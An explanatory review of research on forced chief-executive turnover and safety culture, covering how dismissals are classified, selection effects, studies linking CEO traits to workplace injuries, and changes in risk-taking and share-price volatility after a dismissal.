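# Forced leadership turnover and safety culture in high-stakes organizations

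## Safety culture, forced departures and the problem of cause

Forced leadership turnover occurs when the board, the owners or the authorities push out a chief executive, founder or other head, however the departure is announced. Most research on it examines profits and share prices at ordinary listed companies. In organizations whose failures can kill people, it also matters whether abruptly removing the leader makes the organization safer, less safe or neither. These organizations include nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and, more recently, frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

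Forcing out a chief executive could plausibly improve safety, harm it or change very little. If the chief executive neglected maintenance, the successor may restore its budget. But the dismissal may also prompt engineers who knew the plant's weak points to leave, and middle managers may spend months unsure what the new chief executive will reward. Safety may also change very little, because the night shift follows the same written procedures whoever runs the company.

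These stories combine three effects that should be tracked separately: how much risk the organization takes, whether its experienced staff stay, and whether people follow safety procedures. A cautious successor might reduce risk-taking and still lose half the safety department. The available measures also differ considerably in quality. Finance researchers usually measure risk by volatility, or how widely a company's share price swings, which is very different from the risk of an explosion. Retention is easier to measure because researchers can count departures to calculate collective turnover, the rate at which members leave a unit or organization. To measure adherence to procedures, researchers depend on audits, inspections and incident records. Few studies measure forced dismissal and safety together, so most of the argument has to combine separate evidence about each, and the link between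 them may not hold.

### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It divided safety culture into a framework of policies, resources and reporting lines, for which management is responsible, and the attitude of staff at every level in working within that framework. On this account, senior managers shape the culture through what they do, and an assessor should start with them because their decisions reveal how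 much priority safety really has.

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organization treats danger when safety competes with speed or money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines it as the core values and behaviors that result when leaders and individuals commit together to "emphasize safety over competing goals". A commission leaflet based on the statement gives production, schedule and cost as examples of those goals. The statement is not a regulation, and the commission cannot enforce it against a plant.

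Safety culture is hard to measure. The advisory group expected everyone in the industry to say they already followed its list of good practices, so it added questions to ask staff and signs to look for. The questions include whether people follow the procedure strictly when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. An assessor can also look at unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure, the backlog of work orders and how long safety systems have been out of service. The group thought that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture in the long term. This makes the effects of a dismissal hard to study, because shutdowns in a successor's first year may be due to the predecessor.

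Safety climate is the part of this subject that surveys can measure, namely what staff say about how much their organization really values safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the term in 1980, in a study of manufacturers with high and low accident rates. Griffin and Curcuruto use the now common definition from Zohar's later work, "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". Bergman and Payne, in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research* (2018), distinguish safety culture, which consists of shared motives, identities and values, from safety climate, which consists of what employees believe the organization expects of them. Cooper and Phillips, in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004), treat climate as a component of culture and stress that a survey captures it at one moment.

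Researchers look at both how favorable the survey answers are and how closely colleagues agree. Zohar and Luria (2005) found that work groups differed less from one another, and their members agreed more, where formal procedures left supervisors little discretion. Psychologists still disagree about what the questionnaire should include. In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) found the concept still ambiguous and identified seven core indicators of the priority that safety appears to have at work. Surveys have an advantage over accident counts for studying dismissals because they could detect a change within weeks. But the answers might also reflect distress at the dismissal itself, and a climate score alone cannot distinguish that distress from a change in safety climate.

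### Telling a dismissal from a resignation

Researchers often have to infer why a US chief executive left. A listed company must report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days, but it generally need not give a reason. exechange, a firm whose business is analyzing executives' exits, found no reason in about 30.8% of the announcements it examined for *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). Boards also have a motive to be vague, because calling a dismissal a resignation can preserve the executive's retirement and severance package.

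Many studies of forced turnover use some version of a rule that the finance scholar Robert Parrino published in 1997. As exechange's *State of research* restates it, a departure counts as forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reported a firing, an ouster or unspecified policy differences. Otherwise, a chief executive aged 60 or over counts as leaving voluntarily. A younger one counts as forced out if the newspaper did not give death, poor health or another position as the reason, or if it reported a retirement that the company had not announced at least six months ahead. The researcher then searches the business press and reclassifies a case as voluntary if the person took a comparable job elsewhere or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the company.

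Hermalin and Weisbach, quoted by exechange, think the departures this rule flags are probably real dismissals, but that it misses cases where the press never learned of the pressure. Fee and colleagues object to the cutoff at age 60, which means a departing 59-year-old is almost surely classified as forced out and a 60-year-old almost surely is not. More importantly for safety, they also object that journalists may be more willing to call a departure a firing when the company has been doing badly. If so, the "forced" label partly reflects trouble at the company, and will be correlated with it whatever effect dismissals actually have.

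Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, had coders classify each departure by reading news coverage and company filings instead of applying a formula. They used eight categories: death, illness, dismissal for job performance, dismissal for personal conduct, retirement, a new opportunity, "other" (mainly interim chiefs and mergers) and missing. They assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it. Of 4,141 departures, 870 were dismissals for performance and 153 for conduct, together about 30% of the total when "other" and missing cases are excluded. Each entry includes a short narrative and links to its sources so that anyone who disagrees with the coding can change it. A later release, the *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*, adds both earlier and later years.

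The push-out score, which exechange publishes, grades pressure from 0 to 10. A departure earns a point for each of nine signs:

- oddities in the form of the announcement
- oddities in its language
- an unusual age for leaving
- short notice
- short tenure
- a poor share price
- an opaque reason
- difficult circumstances at the company
- problems with the succession

On a scale where an open firing scores 10, any departure scoring 8 or more counts as forced. Laxman Narasimhan's departure from Starbucks scored 9. The company announced in August 2024 that he was "stepping down" with immediate effect. He was 57 and had run the company for 17 months, its shares had fallen by more than 20%, and his replacement came from another company, Chipotle Mexican Grill. A filing the next day described his exit as a termination "without cause".

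By this measure, 39.8% of the chief executives who left companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed US companies, were forced out in 2025. The figure was 41.6% in 2024, the highest since the series began, and 18.7% in 2017, the lowest. These percentages cover only chief executives who left. Across the whole index, the 134 forced exits in 2024 amount to roughly one company in 22, so dismissal is still unusual at any one organization.

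Other counts are much lower. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* recorded 234 departures in 2025 across stock indices worldwide, and the business site StrongYes, using the same firm's data, put board-led removals at 9%. Differences between the samples explain some of the gap, but the rules for classifying departures also differ. The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) uses an age cutoff of 64, while Parrino used 60.

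Careful researchers disagree about whether the same departures were forced. Gentry and colleagues compared their own data set with three used in published papers. Any two of the four disagreed on between 10% and 25% of cases, and the correlations ran from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the differences were plain coding errors. Others arose because researchers assumed that no company would fire a chief executive and keep that person on the board. One data set recorded Donald Peterson's exit from Avaya as voluntary because he stayed on as chairman for two months, although he had stepped down amid collapsing profits. Another team misclassified Ray Irani's departure from the top job at Occidental Petroleum because he was 75, although he left under pressure from large shareholders. The data sets also treated misconduct differently. These differences can alter results.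 When Gentry and colleagues ran one statistical model on all four data sets, they found no meaningful link between analysts' downgrades and dismissal in one of them.

*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many departures are due to poor performance without classifying each one as forced or voluntary. It treats the rate at which chief executives leave the best-performing companies as the rate that would occur anyway, and attributes any excess at weaker companies to poor performance. By this method, between 38% and 55% of all departures would not have happened had results been good, about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced. Supposedly voluntary exits also rose as performance fell, from 6.8% a year at the very best performers to 13.7% at the very worst. Some of those executives left before the board could dismiss them. The "voluntary"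 comparison group in a safety study therefore probably contains many disguised dismissals, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Even if every dismissal were labeled correctly, it would still be a mistake to compare accident rates at organizations that dismissed their leader with rates at those that did not, because boards do not choose at random whom to dismiss. A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be.

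In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are troubled and 100 are sound. A troubled company that keeps its leader has a 50% chance of getting through the year without an accident, and a sound one has a 90% chance. Dismissing the leader raises that chance by 5 percentage points in either group. But boards dismiss leaders more often when they see trouble, so 80 of the troubled companies dismiss theirs and only 20 of the sound ones do.

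| Invented example | Troubled companies | Sound companies | Accident-free overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the leader | 44 of 80 accident-free (55%) | 19 of 20 accident-free (95%) | 63 of 100 |
| Kept the leader | 10 of 20 accident-free (50%) | 72 of 80 accident-free (90%) | 82 of 100 |

Dismissal helped every kind of company that tried it, but an analyst who sees only the last column, 63% against 82%, concludes that it is dangerous. This false appearance of cause is called the selection effect, and it arises because organizations that dismiss their leaders already differed from those that do not. The effect can also make dismissal look more beneficial than it is, if boards with the discipline to remove a failing chief executive also tend to take safety seriously.

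Real boards do select this way. In *Risk and CEO Turnover*, Bushman, Dai and Wang (2009) found that chief executives were more likely to leave when their company's own share-price volatility was high, even after allowing for performance. They were less likely to leave when market-wide volatility was high. The researchers think boards learn something about a chief executive from swings specific to the company. Whatever the reason, a company that has just lost its chief executive was probably volatile beforehand, so high volatility afterwards proves little. Some measures of dismissal make the problem worse. The push-out score gives points for a weak share price and difficult circumstances, so a company that has just had a disaster starts closer to the "forced" threshold before anyone considers how its leader left.

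### Designs that try to isolate the effect

Matched comparison pairs each company that dismissed its leader with one that kept its leader but looked similar beforehand in size, industry, recent results and ideally accident record. In the invented example, a researcher who could tell troubled companies from sound ones would compare 55% with 50%, and 95% with 90%, and find the true 5-point difference each time. The method depends heavily on making that distinction, but boards act on information that never reaches a database, such as a near miss that wasn't reported outside the plant or a conversation with the chief engineer. Researchers can't match companies on this unrecorded information.

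A before-and-after comparison with a control group instead compares each company with its own past. Before any dismissal, the 100 companies that later dismiss a leader would have had 58 accident-free years between them, and the other 100 would have had 82. Afterwards, the first group's total rises to 63 while the second group's stays at 82. The estimated effect is therefore 5 more accident-free years, which is again correct, and the researcher did not need to know which companies were troubled.

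It is right, though, only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had no one lost a job, which is doubtful. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, found that companies' accounting results, relative to other firms, worsened before a change of chief executive and improved after it. The successor may deserve some of the credit, but unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones under any management. The problem is worse with accidents, which are rare and partly a matter of luck. A board that fires the chief executive after a catastrophe will nearly always see fewer catastrophes the following year, and probably would have if it had fired no one. Anyone comparing an airline's accident record before and after a change of leader has to allow for this.

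Natural experiments use an outside event, such as a death or a change in law, that alters leadership for reasons unrelated to performance, so the board's judgment plays no part. Because a fatal heart attack does not depend on how well a company is run, any later difference is much easier to attribute to the change of leader, and some studies of founders use events of this sort. Such events are scarce. Gentry and colleagues found only 48 deaths in office among 4,141 departures over 19 years in every industry, and hazardous businesses can account for only some of those. A death also differs from a dismissal because it involves no accusation or losing faction, and staff do not have to decide whether to follow the old boss out. A death can show the effect of losing a leader, but applying that result to a firing requires assuming that the fight itself does no further harm or good.

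## How a chief executive's priorities reach daily safety work

A dismissal can change how safe a plant is only if people there work differently afterwards, and most of them never meet the chief executive. In the usual account, the chief executive's priorities reach them through several layers of staff. The chief executive decides whether a late order justifies postponing an inspection. Senior managers see which choice earns approval and make the same one in their own departments. Supervisors learn which rules their managers want enforced when work is behind schedule, and workers judge from their supervisors what the organization really rewards. A worker who concludes that speed matters most may then lose a finger clearing a jammed machine without switching it off.

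### Evidence from 54 organizations

*Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) tested this account by surveying 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees at 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. *New Research* (Tucker and Germain, 2017) reports that public bodies such as health services made up 43% of the sample and manufacturers 20%. The organizations ranged in size from 15 to 3,085 employees.

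Senior managers rated the chief executive on ten practices, such as considering safety when setting production speeds and giving safety staff the power they need. Supervisors rated senior management, and frontline employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries. If one group had answered every question, a disgruntled employee could have given low ratings to everyone from the chief executive to the supervisor, and the ratings would have matched for that reason alone.

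Where the chief executive was more committed to safety, supervisors saw more commitment in senior management. Where supervisors saw that commitment, frontline employees reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. The chief executive's influence on injuries is therefore indirect. Tucker and Germain conclude that chief executives directly influence mainly the senior managers closest to them.

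*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) also reports that where organizations assessed senior managers on safety in their performance reviews, senior management strongly supported safety even under a chief executive who scored poorly on ethical leadership. The reviews partly substituted for a good chief executive. A careless successor might therefore do less harm where such reviews exist, although the successor could later change them.

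Tucker gives the direction of each link in this model but not its size. Simpler correlations from a partly overlapping set of 65 organizations give some idea of the sizes. The chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at 0.63 with senior management's commitment and 0.42 with supervisors' commitment. The correlation with injuries that caused lost working time was −0.33 for the chief executive's commitment, −0.54 for senior management's and −0.47 for supervisors'. Most of these figures are consistent with the chief executive's influence weakening further down the hierarchy. But the chief executive's commitment correlated at 0.62 with employees' own reports of following safety procedures, higher than its correlation with supervisors' commitment. Some of the chief executive's influence may bypass supervisors, perhaps through training budgets or production schedules.

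The 54-organization study has several weaknesses:

- It captured each organization at one moment, and the influence could partly run the other way, since it is easier to look committed to safety when few people are getting hurt.
- The same frontline employees rated the supervisors and reported the injuries, so an injured worker may have marked the supervisor down because of the injury.
- The organizations volunteered, in return for a free report on their safety climate, and many had already signed a provincial safety charter. When the team later posted invitations to about 1,000 organizations outside the charter, 1% responded. Reckless chief executives are probably scarce in the sample.

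In a larger set of 102 organizations, Tucker found no link between any of the leadership ratings and minor injuries. More importantly for judging the effects of a dismissal, the 54-organization study compared chief executives at different organizations and did not follow any organization through a change of chief executive.

### Leaders' traits and injury rates

Other researchers have used official records instead of employees' recollections. Until 2011, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected injury reports from roughly 80,000 private workplaces a year. Several teams have matched these reports to the chief executives of the companies that owned the workplaces.

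Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025), in *Leading safely*, tested whether companies are safer under generalist chief executives. They scored executives on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, whether they had run another company before, and whether they had worked for a conglomerate. Those who scored above the year's median counted as generalists. After adjusting for industry, year and company finances, workplaces under generalists had 0.98 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, or 12.72% of the average rate of 7.7. The gap shrank to 0.51, or about 6.6% of the average, when the researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups of companies more alike. They attribute the gap to better-judged hiring, lighter workloads and better information within the company.

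Childhood experience appears to make a larger difference. Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang identified where more than 500 chief executives had lived between the ages of 5 and 15, and matched those places to county records of natural disasters. Companies whose CEOs had grown up amid severe disasters had almost 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies, according to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*. In Claims Journal, the researchers defined "severe" as the top tenth by economic damage. They found that these CEOs were more likely to invest in safety programs and ease excessive workloads. They suspect that living through a disaster makes children more empathetic.

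Studies of financial risk suggest that living through a disaster can make chief executives either more or less willing to take risks. Bernile and Rau, in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, found that chief executives who had lived through fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst of a disaster were more conservative.

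*Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) examines how chief executives' motivation relates to injuries at large US companies. Prevention-focused chiefs concentrate on avoiding losses and harm, while promotion-focused chiefs concentrate on making gains. Companies with prevention-focused chiefs had fewer injuries, which the researchers attribute to promotion-focused chiefs imposing heavier workloads. This difference was smaller when stock analysts had downgraded the company.

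These results support one another less than they seem to, because all three teams studied large listed US companies and used OSHA records from the same decade, 2002 to 2011. Researchers have also tested many traits, and with enough tests, some traits will correlate with injuries by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that associate overconfident chief executives with more dangerous workplaces and greedy ones with safer workplaces.

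The selection effect can arise in hiring as well as dismissal. Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues found that companies with a stronger corporate culture broke fewer safety rules and spent more on safety, and such companies may also prefer to hire generalists. The disaster study is a little less vulnerable to this problem, because a company's injury record cannot have caused a disaster in its chief executive's childhood. But safer companies could still hire more people who lived through one.

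The records also cover a different kind of danger from the one that matters most at a nuclear plant. Zhang and colleagues drew more of their data from wholesale and retail businesses than from any other sector, and they excluded utilities. The injury rate includes a strained back in a warehouse but not a near miss at a chemical plant that hurts nobody.

### What a successor changes

Differences between chief executives do not prove that replacing one would change injury rates. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing rates in the three years before a change of chief executive with rates in the year of the change and the next three years. In an analysis of 24 matched pairs, rates fell by 1.08 per 100 workers when a generalist took over from someone with narrower experience. In 33 pairs for the opposite change, rates rose by 0.85, though the evidence for that rise is weak.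 When the researchers used Gentry and colleagues' database to exclude departures related to poor performance or misconduct, the fall grew to 1.63 and the rise was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A fall of 1.63 is more than three times the gap between generalists and other chiefs in the team's main company-level comparison. Estimates from so few companies are unstable, and this one is probably too large. The test still suggests that a new chief can affect injuries within about three years. It provides little evidence about dismissal because the researchers did not analyze dismissals separately.

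Better evidence on how staff respond to a new leader comes from schools. *For Good and for Bad*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* by Katherine Klein, David Harrison and four colleagues, covers 112 elementary schools in seven of the largest US districts between 2014 and 2017. Half of the schools changed principal. Klein told Knowledge at Wharton that it is hard to get into many companies before a change of chief executive. But school districts know in advance which schools will get a new principal in the summer, so her team could survey teachers before and after the change. The researchers matched schools within each district on size, age, local income and other factors, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Create Change, New Leaders Should Read the Room*.

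Before any new principal arrived, teachers reported how much they thought their school needed to change. The researchers then looked at how much each principal coached teachers by giving feedback, suggesting improvements, and monitoring and supporting their daily work. Coaching by a new principal raised teachers' collective engagement, meaning how focused and energized they were, if they had wanted change, but lowered it if they had been satisfied. New principals also did badly if they offered little coaching to teachers who wanted help. Test scores rose and fell with engagement, and the improvement was visible two years later. Coaching by principals who had stayed in their jobs had little effect either way, and visionary leadership had no effect under either group.

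Harrison was "gobsmacked" that scores rose, because they rarely do without a large change in resources. Neither university's account says how much scores rose. *Out With the Old, In With the New*, the William T. Grant Foundation's description of the project, noted that earlier research had suggested students' results fall after a school changes principal, but that the decline may have started before the change. Comparing the schools with similar ones that kept their principals helps with this problem. But the researchers did not decide which successors would coach, and those who coached a lot may have differed in other ways.

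If the same pattern holds in dangerous workplaces, staff will watch a successor closely, and hands-on changes to safety practice could do harm as well as good. For example, a maintenance crew may welcome a successor who personally checks work orders if it blames the dismissed chief for skipped repairs, but it may resent the checks and put in less effort if it trusted the old arrangements.

But schools differ from hazardous plants, and a planned summer handover doesn't involve the accusations that surround a dismissal. Teachers see test scores regularly, whereas a plant can go a decade without a serious accident while its safety systems deteriorate, so its workers may sincerely believe that nothing needs to change. Klein advises successors to "read the room", but a successor who followed that advice at such a plant would leave the danger in place.

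### How the layers in between delay a new chief

Principals deal directly with teachers, and sports coaches deal directly with players. In *Management succession and success in a professional soccer team*, an abrupt mid-season change of coach coincided with changes in one team's behavior and results. Harrison warns that large companies may work differently because their chief executives rarely deal directly with employees. A successor at a chemical company has to work through managers the predecessor appointed and supervisors who have enforced the rules the same way for years.

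Tucker's chain and Klein's results suggest that these middle layers delay both the benefit and the damage from a new chief executive, unless the successor also replaces the people in them. This is a prediction, and Tucker lists how long a new leader takes to improve safety culture as a question for future research.

A hypothetical example shows how the delay could build up. Everyone at a company gives safety a priority of 40 out of 100, and then a new chief executive arrives who gives it 80. Every six months, each group moves halfway toward the priority the group above it held at the start of that period.

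| Invented example: priority given to safety | Old senior managers stay: after 1 year | Old senior managers stay: after 2 years | Successor replaces them at once: after 1 year | Successor replaces them at once: after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | 70 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Supervisors | 50 | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| Workers | 40 | 53 | 50 | 68 |

If the old managers stay, workers have not moved toward the successor's priority at all after a year, and have moved less than a third of the way after two. If the successor immediately brings in senior managers who share the new priority, workers move more than two-thirds of the way in two years. The same delays apply when a careless successor takes over a careful company. Workers would keep following procedures for a year while managers above them cared less and less, so a researcher who surveyed only the shop floor would find nothing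 wrong. The delay would also be shorter if senior managers left after the old chief, and the successor replaced them with like-minded people.

Tucker has some data that fit this prediction. He surveyed 31 organizations twice, about a year apart. Ratings of the chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at only 0.51 between the two surveys, compared with 0.84 for senior management and 0.80 for supervisors. Tucker suggests that changes of chief executive may be part of the reason. Ratings of the chief executive thus changed more than ratings of the layers below, as they would if those layers were slow to follow a new chief. But the small number of people rating the chief could also explain the difference. Across the whole project, fewer than five senior managers per organization rated the chief, while about 90 employees rated the layers below, and averages based on so few people vary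 more anyway.

Routine probably helps department heads keep safety work going when the chief executive changes. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Safety Should Be a Performance Driver* describes interviews with 20 heads of departments such as safety and human resources, who saw their jobs mainly as enforcing rules, investigating incidents, running training and tracking injury rates. All of this can continue under almost any chief executive, which may be one reason hospital chiefs appear to make so little difference to patients' outcomes. But routine is unlikely to protect an organization forever. OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture Worker Injuries* points out that safety training for supervisors needs a chief executive whose own behavior sustains its effects.

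Attitudes and enforcement change slowly, but a chief executive can change budgets and staffing much faster. A successor can freeze hiring, cut maintenance overtime or raise production targets in the first week, and the work can become more dangerous before any supervisor thinks differently about safety. Zhang et al. and Qian et al. both trace part of a chief executive's effect on injuries to workloads, which depend on these decisions.

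A cautious successor may also find it hard to resist such cuts. Boards often dismiss a chief executive when results are poor, and Qian and colleagues found that a prevention-focused chief executive made less difference after analysts' downgrades. In the disaster study, the chief executive's background mattered most where the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, as the researchers noted in Claims Journal. A successor probably lacks that power just after the board has fired the previous chief executive, so the first budget may depend more on the board's priorities than on the successor's.

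## Risk-taking before and after a dismissal

A dismissal can affect how much risk companies take even before it happens, because a chief executive who expects to be fired may behave differently. Afterwards, the successor may change course, and chief executives at rival companies may worry that they are next. Most researchers who study these effects measure risk by the volatility of daily share prices, because they can detect a change much sooner that way than from accident rates. But volatility also rises when investors are simply less sure about the person in charge.

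### Chief executives who fear for their jobs

Chief executives have good reason to fear dismissal. Peters and Wagner, in *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium*, cite evidence that those who lose their jobs may be out of work for long periods and typically return to much smaller companies for less pay.

In theory, fear of dismissal could make chief executives either cautious or reckless. A new project costs money before it earns any, and a board may not be able to tell the early losses of a good project from bad management, so a worried chief executive might avoid starting one. But a chief executive who expects to be fired anyway has little to lose by taking a long shot. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". At a hazardous plant, it could mean restarting a damaged unit early to meet an earnings target.

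The evidence mostly suggests that executives become more cautious when they are at risk of dismissal. *Termination risk and managerial risk taking*, a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, reports that a 10% increase in its measure of termination risk was associated with a 5–23% fall in volatility at the median company. The range is wide, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Stock options normally encourage chief executives to make bold investments, because they reward large gains without imposing matching losses. Fear of dismissal seemed to cancel out this incentive among chief executives who were more likely to be fired if an investment failed.

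Bushman and colleagues found that volatile companies are more likely to lose their chief executives, which complicates any such comparison. In a sample of 3,207 departures between 1993 and 2009, 740 of them forced, Peters and Wagner found that dismissals in particular were more likely at volatile companies and in volatile industries. They think one reason is that a chief executive's skills may no longer suit an industry that has changed. But if volatility leads to dismissals, termination risk and volatility should rise together, and in the 2007 paper they moved in opposite directions. The effect of volatility on dismissals is therefore unlikely to explain that result, and may have made the caution look smaller than it was.

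Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, tried to avoid the problem by using the time left on chief executives' contracts. A company that fires its chief executive early usually owes pay for the remaining years. For example, John Mack signed a five-year contract with Morgan Stanley in 2005. Dismissing him in 2006 would have cost more than $182 million, while dismissing him in 2009 would have cost $45 million if his pay had stayed the same. The parties agree on the end date before anyone knows how the company will perform, so the risk of departure can rise as that date approaches without any new trouble at the company.

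Cziraki and Xu collected 3,954 fixed-term contracts that US companies signed with chief executives between 1992 and 2008. Each year closer to expiry made a departure about 21% more likely. They compared the same chief executive at the same company at different times, so lasting differences between executives or companies could not explain the result. When the estimated probability of departure rose by one standard deviation, daily volatility fell by 0.17 percentage points from an average of about 3%. When they estimated that probability from past performance and other company characteristics instead of contracts, the fall was only about 0.035 percentage points.

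One study found no sign that chief executives took more risk to try to save their jobs. Volatility fell most in the fifth of cases with the highest risk of departure, by 0.48 points relative to a group with fairly secure jobs. Chief executives who did not also chair the board reacted more strongly to the risk than those who did, probably because they had less power to prevent a dismissal. Thiele, Kempf and Ruenzi (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, found similar behavior among mutual fund managers. When job loss was a stronger concern than pay, managers whose funds were doing badly at midyear tended to cut risk relative to the leading managers.

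Fear may not fully explain the contract results. A chief executive with four years left has time for a four-year project, while one with six months left may see little point in starting it. In *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts*, the later version of the study, Cziraki and Groen-Xu (2019) favor the similar explanation that time left on the contract encourages long-term projects that are volatile along the way. The contract studies also count departures of every kind, and an expiry date known years ahead is very different from a board revolt. A chief executive with days to save the job might still gamble, and annual data would probably miss it.

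### Caution at rival companies

In *CEO dismissal*, Connelly, Li and colleagues (2020) found that when a company in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, dismissed its chief executive, the chief executives of direct competitors responded by taking less strategic risk. They avoided bold decisions that might make their companies more competitive in the long run but could also cause large swings in performance.

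The researchers used the synthetic control method, which combines data from several unaffected companies into an artificial comparison company that closely resembles the affected one before the event. They also ran an experiment with top executives to test whether job insecurity caused the caution. Both results supported their account.

Connelly and colleagues excluded dismissals over personal or organizational misconduct, because a chief executive who has done nothing wrong can see such a case as irrelevant. This limits what the study can show about safety. When a board fires a chief executive for weak profits, competitors may become more careful with money and might economize on maintenance. They might instead spend more on maintenance if the board fired the executive over a preventable explosion, but the study does not test this.

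Competitors' reactions to a dismissal can also bias studies of the company that dismissed its leader. Researchers often use competitors as the comparison group because they face the same market conditions. But if competitors become more cautious after the dismissal, the company will look riskier by comparison even if it has not changed.

### Volatility after a dismissal

In *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility*, Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg (2003) examined 872 changes of chief executive at large US companies between 1979 and 1995. They counted 152 as forced, using a simpler version of Parrino's rule. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of daily share returns and compared the year after each change with the year that began about two years before it.

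They also matched each company with two others of similar size, one with similar past returns and one with a similar recent change in volatility. They did not choose these companies from the same industry, so caution among direct competitors probably had little effect on the comparison. The table gives their estimates of how much volatility rose in the first year, with and without an adjustment for the company's profitability before the change in leadership.

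| Departure and successor | Number of changes | Rise in volatility | Rise after adjusting for earlier profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, insider | 625 | 2% | 10% |
| Voluntary, outsider | 95 | 9% | 14% |
| Forced, insider | 67 | 19% | 23% |
| Forced, outsider | 85 | 17% | 24% |

Volatility rose most after forced departures, with no detectable difference between insider and outsider successors. After voluntary departures, it rose more under outsiders. The increases had mostly faded by the third year, when the researchers could no longer distinguish those after forced departures from zero. They excluded successors who had left by then, so the later estimates omit some of the most turbulent cases.

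A few companies seem to account for much of the increase in volatility. Before any adjustment, average annualized volatility at companies with a forced departure rose from 33.3% to 43.2%, but the median rose only from 31.7% to 33.3%. The companies that became extremely volatile may matter more for safety than the typical company, which changed little.

The selection effect is a concern here too, because volatility was already rising about a year before forced departures, so part of the measured increase may predate the dismissal. Clayton and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar earlier changes in volatility, and they report similar results when they measure the increase from the year just before the departure. They cannot rule out that boards knew about trouble that investors discovered later. The early rise in volatility may still be consistent with the finding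 that threatened chief executives are cautious, because a chief executive can cancel every risky project while bad news about the old ones continues to move the share price.

The estimates are also old. Forced departures made up 17% of the sample, while exechange, using a different rule, classified about 33% of US chief executives' departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced. Investors might react less now that dismissals are more common, although within the sample the effect grew as dismissals became more frequent. When an insider took over after a forced departure, the increase was 19% in 1979–83 and 31% in 1990–95.

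### How learning about a leader affects volatility

A company's stock price can become more volatile after a change of leader even if the company does nothing riskier. Investors had years to judge the old chief executive but are still learning about the successor's ability from each set of results, so they revise their estimate of the company's value more sharply than before.

A simple learning model makes this precise. Investors begin with some uncertainty about the leader's ability, which the model calls the prior variance. Each year's results give them one new reading of that ability, but luck also affects the results, and the noise variance measures how much. After a number of years in office:

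remaining uncertainty = 1 / (1/prior variance + years/noise variance)

In an invented example, the prior variance is 4 and the noise variance is 16. Uncertainty about the leader is 1/(1/4) = 4 on the first day, 1/(1/4 + 4/16) = 2 after four years, and 1/(1/4 + 12/16) = 1 after twelve years. Replacing a leader of twelve years with an equally able newcomer therefore quadruples the uncertainty.

In the same model, a single bad year lowers investors' estimate of the leader by a fraction of the shortfall from expected results. That fraction is the remaining uncertainty about the leader divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the noise variance. The last column of the table shows this drop when results are 10 points worse than investors expected.

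| Invented example: years in office | Remaining uncertainty | Fall in the estimate of the leader's ability after a result 10 points below expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| 12 | 1 | 0.6 points |

Investors react more than three times as strongly to a bad year under a new leader as they would have to the same result under the old one. The share price swings more, although the risk in the company's operations has not changed.

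Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2015), in *Learning About CEO Ability and Stock Return Volatility*, found a similar pattern in real share prices. Volatility falls the longer a chief executive stays, quickly at first and then more slowly, much as uncertainty in the invented example falls by 2 in the first four years and by only 1 in the next eight. The study found this even when the appointment was unrelated to the company's condition, so boards' tendency to change leaders in turbulent times cannot fully explain it. Volatility also fell faster when investors had a clearer view of how the company was doing.

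Clayton and colleagues tested the idea by estimating how strongly share prices responded to a given difference between a company's quarterly earnings and analysts' forecasts. The estimated response was about twice as strong in the year after a change of chief executive (0.37) as it was two years before the change (0.18). By the third year after the change, it had fallen to 0.14.

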